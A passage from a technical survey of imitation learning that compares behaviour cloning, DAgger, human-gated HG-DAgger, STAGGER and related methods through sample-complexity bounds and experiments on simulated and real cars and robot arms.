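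$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}.$$

For the car $R=T$, so the bound grows linearly with the horizon.

An elementary argument shows where the second factor of $T$ goes. Let $q$ be the probability that a deterministic policy disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. It makes no difference which of them drives when we measure $q$, because with the same chance events the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement. A policy reproduces $n$ independent demonstrations exactly with probability $(1-q)^n\le e^{-qn}$. Allowing for all the policies in $\Pi$, with probability at least $1-\eta$ every policy that reproduces all the demonstrations has $q\le\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)/n$. An episode without a disagreement costs what the expert's would, and any other episode costs at most $R$ more, so

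$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\frac{R\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}.$$

The paper's proof uses the same main idea, but it measures the difference between the two policies with the Hellinger distance, a distance between probability distributions, so it also covers policies that choose actions at random.

The older bound is still correct. But a policy that errs independently at 1% of steps makes at least one error in 63% of 100-step demonstrations, so ten demonstrations would almost certainly reveal an error. A learner that can reach zero error therefore does not stay at $\epsilon = 0.01$ as it gets more demonstrations.

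The growth is linear only if $\ln|\Pi|$ does not depend on $T$, as when one network picks the action at every step. If each step has its own policy, $\ln|\Pi|$ is proportional to $T$ and the growth is quadratic again. The table gives the order of the bounds for $R=T$, without constants and small logarithmic factors. $\Pi_1$ is the set of choices for a single step.

| Policy class | Cloning, $n$ demonstrations | DAgger, $n$ fully labelled episodes |
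|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps | $T\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $uT\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
| A separate policy for each step | $T^2\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ | $uT\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$ |

DAgger has an advantage only in the second row, and robot policies nearly always belong in the first. A sharper analysis of DAgger could not do much to change this. Theorem 2.2 shows that for any $n$ and $T$, there is a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $u=1$ such that for any method, interactive or not, some expert makes the expected extra cost at least $cT/n$, where $c$ is a fixed constant.

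A similar example shows why. Suppose each drive has a $1/n$ chance of being foggy from start to finish, and the two candidate policies differ only in fog. With probability about 0.37, none of the $n$ training drives is foggy. The learner then has to guess between the policies, and if it guesses wrong, it errs at every step of every foggy drive. Letting the learner drive during training doesn't help, because its actions don't affect the weather.

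Interaction can still help for other reasons. In one family of two-step problems, the expert's first action is random in a complicated way, but an imperfect copy of it does no harm if the second action corrects it. DAgger learns the correction and matches the expert after a number of episodes that depends only on the desired confidence. Cloning has to copy the first action, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with the size of the problem. A human gate would also supply the second-step label if the person takes over at that step.

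**Experts who vary.** People do not always do the same thing in the same state. Corollary 3.1 covers random experts and replaces the bound above by one of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}}+\frac{R\ln n\,\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the sum over steps of the expected squared difference between the cost of the action the expert took and the average cost of the expert's actions. A driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right adds nothing to $\sigma^2$ if both sides cost the same. If the expert's actions differ in cost, $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $T^2$, and then some problems require on the order of $T^2$ episodes with any method, including one in which the expert labels every state the learner visits.

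### When no policy in the class matches the expert

A learner that observes less than the driver may be unable to copy the driver exactly. Let $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ be the smallest per-step error on the expert's states that any policy in $\Pi$ can reach. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ordinary cloning then has an extra cost of order

$$RT\left(\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}+\epsilon_{\text{apx}}\right),$$

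and in general this cannot be improved. With $R=T$ and unlimited data, what remains is the quadratic term $T^2\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three cases, and the learner can do without labels on its own states in the one between "easy" and "hard". In this "Goldilocks" regime, no policy matches the expert, but the coverage constant $C$ is finite. Cloning still incurs the factor $C$ there. Their method, ALICE, removes this factor without new labels by running the learner in a simulator and using the states the learner visits to correct the loss on the old demonstrations.

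In its simplest form the correction is a change of weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat\pi}}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\frac{d_{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_{\pi^*}(s)}\,\ell(s,\pi)\right].$$

Computing the right-hand side requires the expert's labels only on the expert's own states. The learner's states are used only to estimate the ratio, which is at most $C$. Those states depend on the policy that the weights help to train, so Spencer and colleagues first analyse a version that trains a separate policy for each step in order. The earlier policies are then already fixed when the ratio for the next step is computed. The resulting extra cost is of order $T\epsilon$, as with DAgger.

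Human-gated data contain both labeled demonstrations and long unlabeled stretches of the learner's own driving. HG-DAgger discards the unlabeled stretches, although they could be used to decide which demonstrations deserve more weight. But in the three-state example, reweighting the "straight" labels at Centre would not teach the learner to steer back from Off-centre. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but they do not measure $C$ on a real robot.

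### Continuous actions

The results for discrete actions depend on the learner matching the expert exactly at most steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can't be expected to do this when the action is a steering angle. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can estimate a smooth function on an interval to within about $1/n$, but the probability that its estimate is exactly right at a new point can be zero. Its 0–1 loss is then 1 for every $n$. Rounding the angles to a finite set of values introduces small errors that can grow.

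Their main theorem concerns systems that look benign. A disturbance fades exponentially both when the expert drives and when nobody steers at all. The expert is deterministic and smooth. The learner must return a "simple" policy, which means that it is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same random noise in every state, if any. For any whole numbers $k\ge1$ and $s\ge2$, Theorem 1 provides a family of such problems with the following two properties:

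- Some method that returns simple policies has an average error on the expert's states of at most $C_1n^{-s/k}$.
- For every method that returns simple policies, some problem in the family gives an extra cost of at least $C_2\min\{1.05^T n^{-s/k},\,1/(ML^2)\}$ when the learner runs alone.

Here $L$ and $M$ limit how fast the policy's output and its slope can change, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on $k$ and $s$. So the cost can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, $1.05^T$ is about 130 at $T=100$, which would turn an offset of one centimetre into 1.3 metres, and about 17,000 at $T=200$.

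The proof uses two candidate worlds, each with its own dynamics and expert. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would make the other unstable, and the demonstrations are too few to tell the worlds apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would copy neither expert. A simple policy that fits the demonstrations well must risk making one of the worlds unstable, where small errors multiply.

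The theorem is about the worst problem in a family, so it doesn't predict how well cloning will work on a given robot. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a simulated walking figure with continuous joint commands did about equally well at every horizon tested, though the learner had the same network architecture as the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues have a stronger result for systems that are unstable without steering. On some of these problems, every method that learns only from demonstrations fails, however complex its policies.

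Neither result applies to DAgger or human gating, because these methods collect labels away from the expert's path. But no theorem shows that takeovers supply enough of these labels.

The missing labels need not be on the learner's own states, either. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two changes to cloning prevent the exponential growth. One, for systems that are stable without steering, is to have the learner predict a "chunk" of several actions and carry them out without looking at the state again. If the chunks are long enough, Theorem 1 bounds the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories by the error on the demonstrations times a constant that does not depend on $T$. The necessary length is proportional to $1/\ln(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the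 factor by which a disturbance shrinks at each step. For $\rho=0.9$ this is about 9.5 steps, times a logarithm of the system's other constants. The theorem also requires the policy to stabilise the dynamics that it implicitly assumes.

When the system is unstable without steering, the expert can drive while a machine adds small random disturbances to the executed commands. The labels are the expert's undisturbed commands, so they show how the expert recovers from small offsets. Some demonstrations must be free of noise, because training only on noisy ones can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated, adaptive interaction with the expert is unnecessary. Their guarantee assumes that the expert's own driving makes disturbances fade, which is a continuous counterpart of a small $u$, and that the expert's commands stay good under the noise. A person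 may find a randomly twitching car as hard to drive as one that shares control with a learner. The theorem does not address this because it treats the expert as a fixed policy $\pi^*$.

### Counting labels instead of episodes

The comparison between cloning and DAgger changes when each label has a price. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, analyse a method called STAGGER, which asks the expert for one label per episode. In round $n$, it works as follows:

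1. The current policy $\pi^n$ drives a whole episode alone.
2. The method picks one of the $T$ steps uniformly at random and asks what the expert would have done in that state.
3. An online learning algorithm updates its weights on the policies in $\Pi$, using the log loss on that one label.

The final learner picks one of the $N$ policies at random at the start of each episode. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and belongs to the finite class $\Pi$, that the recoverability constant is $u$, and that the online algorithm is exponential weights, which lowers a policy's weight each time it assigns low probability to a label. Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

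$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|+2\ln(1/\eta)}{N}.$$

The numerator does not grow with $N$ because the expert's policy has zero loss on every label, and the total loss of exponential weights exceeds that of the best policy by at most $\ln|\Pi|$. Since each labelled state is a random draw from the states that $\pi^n$ visits, a small total loss on the labels implies that the policies rarely disagree with the expert on their own states. The term $2\ln(1/\eta)$ allows for unlucky draws. Theorem 2.2 of Ross and colleagues then bounds the extra cost relative to the expert by $uT$ times the rate of disagreement.

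The table shows what the bounds require to guarantee at most 10 extra steps off the road, for a million candidate policies, $T=100$, $u=10$ and $\eta=0.05$.

| Method | Episodes | Expert labels | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, by Corollary 2.1 | 1,400 | 140,000 | 7.8 hours |
| Cloning, by the elementary argument | 170 | 17,000 | 57 minutes |
| STAGGER, by Theorem 3 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 11 hours |

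The last two rows give the fair comparison, since much of the first figure comes from the constant 8. STAGGER needs about a ninth of the labels but over ten times as much driving. Li and Zhang count only labels. If an interactive label counts as $c$ demonstration labels, they find an advantage for interactive labeling when $c$ is much smaller than $R/u$, which is 10 for the car. Labeling from a recording may easily take several times as much effort per label as recording labels while driving.

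In simulated locomotion tasks of 1,000 steps, STAGGER often matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. A neural network provided the labels, so the experiments do not test whether people can label reliably. The tasks also had continuous actions, which the theorem does not cover.

A human gate cannot replace step 2, because the person never labels the states they consider safe. The same online algorithm run on takeover labels still keeps its total loss below $\ln|\Pi|$, but this bound applies only to the gated loss. Li and Zhang say a short stretch of corrections may take less effort than labeling the same states separately, and they leave modeling that effort to future work.

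Starting from demonstrations, as HG-DAgger does, is easier to justify. Li and Zhang's second method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts a demonstration and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Theorem 5 bounds its extra cost by a constant times the smaller of two terms,

$$\frac{R\ln(|\tilde\Pi|/\eta)}{N_{\text{off}}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{uT\ln(|\Pi_{bc}|/\eta)}{N},$$

where $N_{\text{off}}$ is the number of demonstrations, $\Pi_{bc}$ is the set of remaining policies, and $\tilde\Pi$ is the larger class one gets by combining the choices of different policies at different steps.

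Combining demonstrations with STAGGER can do far better than using either alone. In their example, an agent walks along a cliff edge with a safe slope beside it and a rest area below the slope. Any wrong action at the edge is fatal. The expert never enters the rest area, so a cloned policy that strays there gets stuck. An agent trained with STAGGER alone keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned the edge. With both, the agent learns the edge from demonstrations and then needs only a handful of labels to learn how to leave the rest area. A human gate would probably do as well here, because a person who sees the agent stuck will take over and show the way out. Choosing states at random matters when a failure is hard to recognize as it happens, as at Off-centre.

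### Letting the learner decide when to ask

A learner that chooses when to call the expert can do so whenever its data don't determine the right action. A simple version of this rule tracks the version space, the set of policies in $\Pi$ that match every label so far. The learner calls the expert when two of these policies choose different actions in the current state. The expert then acts, and the action becomes a new label.

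Suppose again that the expert is deterministic and belongs to $\Pi$. The expert's policy then never leaves the version space, so when the gate doesn't trigger, all remaining policies agree with the expert and the learner does what the expert would do. The unseen loss $h$ and the missed errors $M$ from the earlier analysis are therefore zero. The assisted car drives just like the expert, and the learner alone has an extra cost of at most $pT$.

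This gate also stops firing eventually. Each time it fires, at least two policies disagree, so the label rules out at least one of them. It can fire at most $|\Pi|-1$ times during training, so the average of $p$ over $N$ episodes is at most $(|\Pi|-1)/N$. For a million policies, this bound is far too weak to be useful. A label usually rules out many policies, but if each policy differs from the others only in one state of its own, the learner must ask about those states one at a time. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* says that active methods, such as that of Sekhari and colleagues, need fewer samples, but only under strong distributional assumptions.

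A learner can ask less often by using a smaller committee. In *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), the learner runs one policy from the version space and stops as soon as any of a few "validator" policies, also from the version space, disagrees with it. It is hard to choose validators that will disagree before the learner departs from the expert, because the expert's policy is unknown. The key step is to treat this choice as a game against a challenger, which may be any policy in the version space. If $K$ validators and the challenger are drawn independently from the same distribution, then by symmetry the challenger disagrees with the learner strictly before every validator with probability at most $1/(K+1)$. A standard result about zero-sum games then gives a way to choose $K$ validators at random that works about equally well against every challenger, including the expert.

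Their setting is harder than the one in this analysis. The learner has $m$ labelled demonstrations from one environment and must act in another, where the same actions may have different effects. From the new environment it has only $n$ recordings of the states that the expert visited, without the actions. For a tolerance $\zeta$, let

$$Z=\left(\lceil\log_2(5/\eta)\rceil\lceil2/\zeta\rceil+1\right)\ln|\Pi|+\ln(5/\eta).$$

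Leaving out a computational error that can be made as small as one likes, Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the learner stops in at most a share $2Z/m$ of episodes in the old environment. In the new one, its cost up to the stop exceeds the expert's over the same steps by at most

$$R\left(\zeta+\sqrt{\frac{2\zeta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\right).$$

The expert and the policies in $\Pi$ are deterministic here, and $\Pi$ contains the expert. With a million policies, $\zeta=0.1$, $\eta=0.05$ and 100,000 trajectories of each kind, the learner stops in at most 4% of episodes in the old environment, and its extra cost in the new one is at most 22 steps out of 100. The guarantee is meaningful but loose, and it does not ensure that the learner will rarely stop in the new environment, where a large change in dynamics may make it stop immediately.

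A learner could satisfy a bound on the cost up to the stop by handing over just before a crash. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyze the relay from the conditional bound, in which an expert takes over at the stop and finishes the episode. Their Lemma 4.2 bounds the relay's extra cost by how far the learner's driving before the stop differs in distribution from the expert's. If the expert is random, the bound also contains the variance $\sigma^2$ from above. None of this requires labels on the learner's own states, because the stop comes before the learner has left the expert's path.

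The rule is provable because a committee that does not flag a state is unlikely to have missed a departure from the expert, and one can compute the chance that it has, which is not possible for a person who does not intervene. The guarantee depends on the learner's uncertainty being accurate. If $\Pi$ leaves out the expert, all its policies can agree on a wrong action. Goel and colleagues extend their method to this case, with guarantees that weaken as the mismatch grows.

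### Random labels in the unassisted stretches

One can also keep the human gate and add the random labels suggested earlier by drawing one random step from each episode. If the learner was in control at that step, the person labels it afterwards, which gives what we can call an audit label.

The argument behind STAGGER works for any distribution of states that is settled before the random draw, so it also works for an episode with takeovers. Assume again a deterministic expert in a finite $\Pi$ and correct labels. Exponential weights on the audit labels then keep the average disagreement on the assisted car's states, including the unseen loss, below $(\ln|\Pi|+2\ln(1/\eta))/N$. Following the learner to the first takeover, as in the conditional bound, and adding $p_iT$ for removing the person gives

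$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(\hat\pi_i)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\,\frac{\ln|\Pi|+2\ln(1/\eta)}{N}+\frac TN\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i.$$

This combination does not come from a published paper. It replaces the unseen loss with a quantity that training drives to zero. With a million policies and an average takeover probability of 0.05, the guarantee after 2,000 drives is at most $9.9+5=14.9$ extra steps. After 200 drives the first term alone is 99, so a few audit labels are not enough for the theorem.

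Audits can also measure a finished learner, and the sampling error is then easy to compute. Suppose a frozen learner disagrees with the driver at 2% of steps while it is in control. With one audit per episode, 300 episodes estimate this rate with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Since the bound multiplies the rate by $uT=1{,}000$, this error amounts to 8 steps off the road, and reducing it to one step would take about 19,600 episodes. If the audits find no disagreements, 3,000 of them are enough to put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which corresponds to one step in the bound.

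Asking for ten labels per episode instead of one helps when the learner's disagreements with the expert are scattered across drives, because ten labels from one drive are then nearly as informative as one label from each of ten drives. It helps little when the learner disagrees throughout one drive in fifty and nowhere else, because the ten labels from any drive are then all the same and the standard error hardly changes. For a related reason, Li and Zhang label only one state per episode, so that the online algorithm can learn from each label before the next drive.

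Weighting causes another difficulty if audit labels join the takeover labels in HG-DAgger's training set. For an unbiased estimate of the loss over a 100-step drive, each takeover label should have weight 1/100, because the person labelled every takeover step. The audit label represents all the unassisted steps, so it should have weight 1. A single audit label would then count about eight times as much as twelve takeover labels combined, and an occasional mistaken label could change the learner's behavior substantially. Equal weights would make training more stable, but the loss would again reflect little of the learner's performance on the unassisted stretches.

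Label errors may be a bigger problem than variance. The students in Laskey and colleagues' study reproduced their own actions poorly when they labelled recordings. If 5% of audit labels are wrong, a perfect learner will show about 5% disagreement. The factor $uT$ turns that into 50 steps, and more audits would not reduce it. Audits also count harmless disagreement, so the learner that weaves inside its lane would still fail. For that learner, it would be better to ask the person whether the action was acceptable than what they would have done. The answers bear directly on the missed errors $M$, which are at most $T$ times the share of steps with unacceptable actions, but they depend on how well the person judges an action's consequences.

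The person could also give the audit label while in control of the car. A computer would pick a random step in advance, count down so that the driver's hands are on the wheel, and hand over control at that step. Unless there was an earlier takeover, the learner would still have reached that state by itself. The earlier objection that random takeovers raise $p$ therefore would not apply, as long as the analysis used only the first label and ignored the rest of the drive. The poor steering that Teegavarapu and colleagues saw during takeovers could still affect the label, though the countdown might reduce this problem. None of the experiments described here has tested this procedure.

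## How well does human-gated imitation work without the guarantee?

With a capable expert, human-gated imitation usually beats behavioural cloning and needs fewer expert labels, but the learner often performs much worse than the expert. The comparison with DAgger is less clear. Three of the studies below compare the two methods, but in two of them the baseline called DAgger does not meet the conditions of DAgger's theorem.

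### Against DAgger

In the original HG-DAgger experiment, a car had to weave between stationary cars placed about every 30 metres in randomly chosen lanes of a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues first trained a policy by behavioural cloning on 10,000 expert labels. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger then each refined it over five rounds of about 2,000 new labels. In simulated tests on the same eight obstacle layouts, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods.

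The DAgger in this comparison never let the learner drive alone. The expert's weight $\beta$ started at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 each round, so the expert still chose 44% of the actions in the fifth and last round. For a 100-step episode, the bound on the shift in states rules out nothing until $\beta$ falls below 1/100, which would have taken 29 rounds at that pace. HG-DAgger therefore beat a DAgger that had stopped early in its schedule, and whose labels came from a driver who shared control with the learner at random.

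The methods also received the same number of labels but drove for different amounts of time. If a driver takes over for 12 steps in every 100, collecting 2,000 takeover labels requires about 16,700 steps, whereas DAgger gets 2,000 labels from 2,000 steps. Matching the number of labels is fair if labels are harder to get than driving time, but it gives HG-DAgger's learner several times more driving and so more chances to make mistakes that training can correct.

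Luo and colleagues used three simulated robots: a hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a hopper. Their DAgger baselines also rely on interventions. In one, the expert steps in when its action differs from the learner's by more than a threshold, and in the other it steps in at random. Neither labels every state the learner visits, so this experiment doesn't test the 2011 algorithm. The simulated experts' skill ranged from about 10 to about 110 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

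| Robot | Expert | HG-DAgger | "DAgger" with threshold | Cloning | RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Strongest (90) | 73.5 | 78.1 | 54.1 | 88.5 |
| Pen | Average of three | 54.0 | 40.9 | 54.1 | 77.8 |
| Walker | Strongest (110) | 53.6 | 57.9 | 44.5 | 109.0 |
| Walker | Average of three | 36.8 | 30.3 | 44.5 | 103.8 |
| Hopper | Strongest (110) | 80.3 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 109.2 |
| Hopper | Average of three | 48.7 | 42.9 | 64.8 | 108.5 |

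Averaged over the three expert levels, HG-DAgger beats the threshold version on every robot. With the strongest expert, it scores lower on the pen and the walker, but the difference on each of the three robots is smaller than the reported spread of HG-DAgger's scores.

Spencer and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with a version of DAgger in which the expert labels every state the learner visits. In their simulation, a small car learned to drive down a hallway and around a sharp corner. HG-DAgger, which leaves the learner's own driving unlabelled, did about as well as DAgger for the same total amount of driving and better for the same number of expert labels.

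The set-up favored HG-DAgger, though. The simulated expert used the same kind of score function as the learner, so the policy class contained the expert. The gate scored each learner action as the expert would and triggered as soon as the score crossed a threshold, which is close to the ideal gate in the conditional bound. The performance measure was the learner's extra cost on a fixed set of test states, so it doesn't show how well the learner drives in states it reaches by itself.

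Results were less favourable in a second simulation, a racing game in which the learner had to steer. The expert was a small neural network that often scored similar-looking states very differently, so it took over erratically. HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) both learned faster than DAgger at first but then plateaued. The learner used the expert network's internal features and could have reproduced its policy exactly, so a limited policy class doesn't explain the plateau. For HG-DAgger, the most likely cause is that the erratic gate selected the wrong states for labelling, although the expert's weakness may have contributed.

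### Against cloning

The clearest gains over cloning come from real cars. Kelly and colleagues tested one policy per method on a full-size vehicle, with simulated obstacles in five random layouts. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each covered about a kilometre. If the cloned and HG-DAgger policies were equally likely to leave the road, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that the cloned policy made all six departures. A difference of one collision is too small to distinguish the methods, and Kelly and colleagues warn that they have too little data for firm conclusions.

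When Spencer and colleagues trained a small physical car to take a right turn, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with fewer expert labels than EIL, while cloning never learned to do so. HG-DAgger needed about eight 70-step rounds and EIL about sixteen. The person drove about 40% of the steps in the HG-DAgger run, compared with 12% in the running example. The resulting policy drove about 1.6 times as jerkily as EIL's. It stayed an average of 0.44 metres from obstacles, compared with 0.40 for EIL and 0.68 for the human.

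Cai and colleagues compared the methods in two simulators, with a neural network as the expert. In MetaDrive the learner drives through heavy traffic, and in MiniGrid it opens doors to find its way through four rooms. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested the best policy from each over 50 episodes.

| Method | Labels in MetaDrive | Success in MetaDrive | Labels in MiniGrid | Success in MiniGrid |
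|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 61% | 200 | 20% |
| PVP | 400 | 62% | 200 | 34% |
| The expert itself | – | 84% | – | 78% |

In traffic, HG-DAgger succeeded nearly twice as often as behavioral cloning with fewer than half the labels. It still failed in many drives that the expert would have completed, and in MiniGrid it failed four times out of five. Cai and colleagues gave HG-DAgger a small budget of 2,000 supervised steps, which included steps where the human only watched. More rounds might have narrowed the gap with the expert.

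In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, HG-DAgger's average score is lower than cloning's on the walker and the hopper and equal to it on the pen. Weak experts account for this. With the strongest expert, HG-DAgger beats cloning on all three robots, but with the weakest it scores only 28.5, 11.9 and 25.2. DAgger's guarantee is also relative to the expert, so low scores after copying a bad one don't contradict the theory. The walker result is more troubling, because HG-DAgger scored only 53.6 with excellent labels from an expert that scores 110.

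When the same expert stepped in at random with a probability of 85%, HG-DAgger scored 112.7 on the walker. The expert was in control most of the time, so it labelled most of the visited states and left little room for unseen loss. The gain may instead come from the large number of labels it supplied. On the pen and the hopper, random takeovers improved the score by less than seven points.

Full demonstrations can also beat takeovers outright, as they did in most of the simulations of Zhao and colleagues.

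### Against methods that use the rest of the drive

EIL, RLIF and PVP also train on the steps that the learner drives. Human-gated imitation discards those steps, so comparing it with these methods gives a rough idea of how useful the discarded data are.

PVP (proxy value propagation) trains a value function on the human takeovers and extends it to the learner's own steps. In the traffic simulator, PVP matched HG-DAgger with fewer than half as many labels.

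EIL's gain depends on the supervisor's tolerance. Spencer and colleagues tested five takeover thresholds for the simulated expert, with a fixed 200 steps of driving. An eager supervisor used many labels and kept the learner from making mistakes it needed to learn from. A very passive one gave almost no corrections, and the learner failed. The best threshold was in between, as one would expect from the conditional bound, where eagerness raises $p$ and passivity raises $M$. They tested only EIL this way, but a passive supervisor should hurt HG-DAgger at least as much, because a drive without a takeover adds nothing to its dataset.

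Zhu and colleagues found the largest differences, in a study where human experts supervised simulated cars in fast, dense traffic. The researchers asked the experts to tolerate larger errors as training went on, so some of the delay in their takeovers was deliberate. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), trains on the corrections and on a cost function learned from pairs of driving segments. A segment that ended in a takeover must have a higher cost than one that didn't, if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the segment with the takeover. The policy then avoids high-cost actions even in states without labels.

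| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance, in simulator units | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway | Drives that ended in a crash or off the road | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Drives completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout | Drives that ended in a crash or off the road | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | Drives completed | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Intersection | Drives that ended in a crash or off the road | 45% | 44% | 40% |

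On the highway, HG-DAgger's learner crashed or left the road in 85% of its drives, even though the dataset held more than 2,200 expert interventions. EIL did even worse because it treats everything outside its window of bad steps as good, which is wrong when the expert takes over late.

Part of LfDI's advantage comes from extra unsupervised drives. Without them, it covered 833 units and 50% of its drives ended early. This version trained on the same takeovers as HG-DAgger, adding only the unassisted stretches and the experts' ratings of their own delay. In a control, the cost function learned from expert-driven states alone, and the policy covered 381 units with 84% of drives ending early. The gain therefore came from the timing of takeovers and the unassisted stretches. At the intersection the gain was small, possibly because other cars often blocked the road, which limits how many drives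 any policy can complete.

### People supervising robot arms

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared six algorithms in 48 runs supervised by people, allowing 8,000 steps to learn to lift an object in simulation and 12,000 to learn to move a can. They tested the policies over 100 episodes. HG-DAgger reached what they call non-trivial performance but did worse than their own method, Q-OIL, which learns from a task reward and treats corrections as hints about where to explore. They attribute the gap to HG-DAgger copying imperfect corrections.

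RLIF did not learn within the training budget. This reverses the ranking of Luo and colleagues, whose RLIF beat HG-DAgger by a wide margin on all three robots. One possible reason is that their simulated expert intervened in the way RLIF's theory assumes, whereas people react to lost progress. Another is the short training budget, since RLIF can work with people. In a separate test, a human operator used it to bring a real arm to 100% success at inserting a peg within six rounds, or about 20 minutes.

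Other manipulation results for human-gated imitation are also modest. In the headset study by Jiang and colleagues, success rates after ordinary takeovers were 20% to 56%.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. They fine-tuned it on 25 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a small second network to adjust its actions while a person supervised. They compared Q-OIL with a baseline that combines a task reward with copying the corrections, but did not include HG-DAgger. On a task where two arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, the baseline finished none of its 30 tests and Q-OIL finished half. On a pouring task, the baseline succeeded in 3 of 10 tests and Q-OIL in 7 of 10. These results suggest that copying corrections adds little when the hard part is a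 precise final movement, but they do not show how well imitation alone would have worked.

On the backpack task, the supervisor controlled 25.2% of the steps for the baseline and 18.1% for Q-OIL. On the pouring task, the figures were 23.8% and 10.7%. These are averages over training, so they do not show whether takeovers became rarer. They are also shares of steps, whereas the bounds need the share of *episodes* with a takeover, which may be much higher.

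### Why it works as well as it does

The simulated gate may partly explain why human-gated imitation does well in some experiments. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the neural expert intervenes when the learner's action differs from its own by more than a tolerance. Zhu and colleagues' gate for a simulated humanoid adds up the squared differences between the two actions. With such gates, the unlabeled states are mostly those where learner and expert nearly agree, so the loss on them is small by design. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues report that HG-DAgger and the other methods all come close to the expert on the humanoid task once they have enough interventions. Under human supervision on the highway, HG-DAgger did not come close even with 2,200 interventions, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

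The initial demonstrations may teach the learner to follow the normal path so well that it seldom reaches dangerous states that the expert hasn't labelled. Kelly and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a driving policy made up of several neural networks. They measured how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over, and used the average over the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. Then they started the trained policy in simulated states on either side of the threshold, all close to obstacles. The policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre where the networks disagreed less than the threshold, and 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures where they disagreed more. The networks probably agreed where the training data were dense, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the takeover labels.

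Initial demonstrations are not always necessary. HG-DAgger began with one demonstration on the small car and none in the traffic simulator, and it beat cloning in both. An untrained learner's actions differ from the expert's at almost every step, so under an action-difference gate the expert's first takeovers are close to full demonstrations.

A network may also generalise from labelled states to similar unlabelled ones. This should be easier with continuous steering, where a roughly correct action still helps, than with discrete moves. HG-DAgger did get closer to the expert in MetaDrive, which has continuous steering, than in MiniGrid, but it also had more than four times as many labels in MetaDrive.

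Cai and colleagues came close to measuring this. Their expert can give an action in any state, so they computed how often the learner disagreed with it in dangerous states, where the expert would brake or turn sharply, whether or not the expert was in control at the time. Disagreement fell quickly for PVP, about as fast as for their own method. But PVP also learns from unassisted steps, and they reported no such curve for HG-DAgger.

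A robot that drops a pen beside a bowl can often pick it up and try again, so one mistake does little harm, whereas one mistake in fast traffic may end the drive. Zhu and colleagues had raised the speed limit and the number of cars to make their simulated driving harder, and HG-DAgger's worst result came from the highway. This fits the role of the recoverability constant $u$, but none of these experiments varied $u$ while holding the rest of the task fixed.

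Takeovers became rarer in some studies. HG-DAgger's driver gave fewer labels in the final round of the original experiment, and RLIF's intervention rate on the pen task fell as success rose. But HG-DAgger's expert drove 45% of the steps in MetaDrive, and the highway learner kept needing help. A falling rate is weak evidence of why the learner improved, because it is mostly a result of the improvement. It can also fall only because the supervisor has become more tolerant.

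These experiments isolate the effects of the gate and of the labels, but none isolates any of the four explanations in bold. With equal amounts of expert data, longer delays lowered HG-DAgger's reward on the humanoid task. With simulated supervisors of varying skill, HG-DAgger was competitive only when the corrections were perfect. On the highway, adding information from the unassisted stretches cut the share of drives that ended early from 85% to 50%.

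### The missing comparison

A direct test would keep the drives fixed and vary only the labels. Researchers would record a set of supervised drives and obtain the expert's action at every step. They would train one policy on all the labels and another only on the labels from takeovers, then let both drive alone. Any systematic difference in their driving would be due to the missing labels. A third policy, trained on the same number of labels as the second but from randomly chosen steps, would show whether labels from takeovers are more useful than an equal number of random ones.

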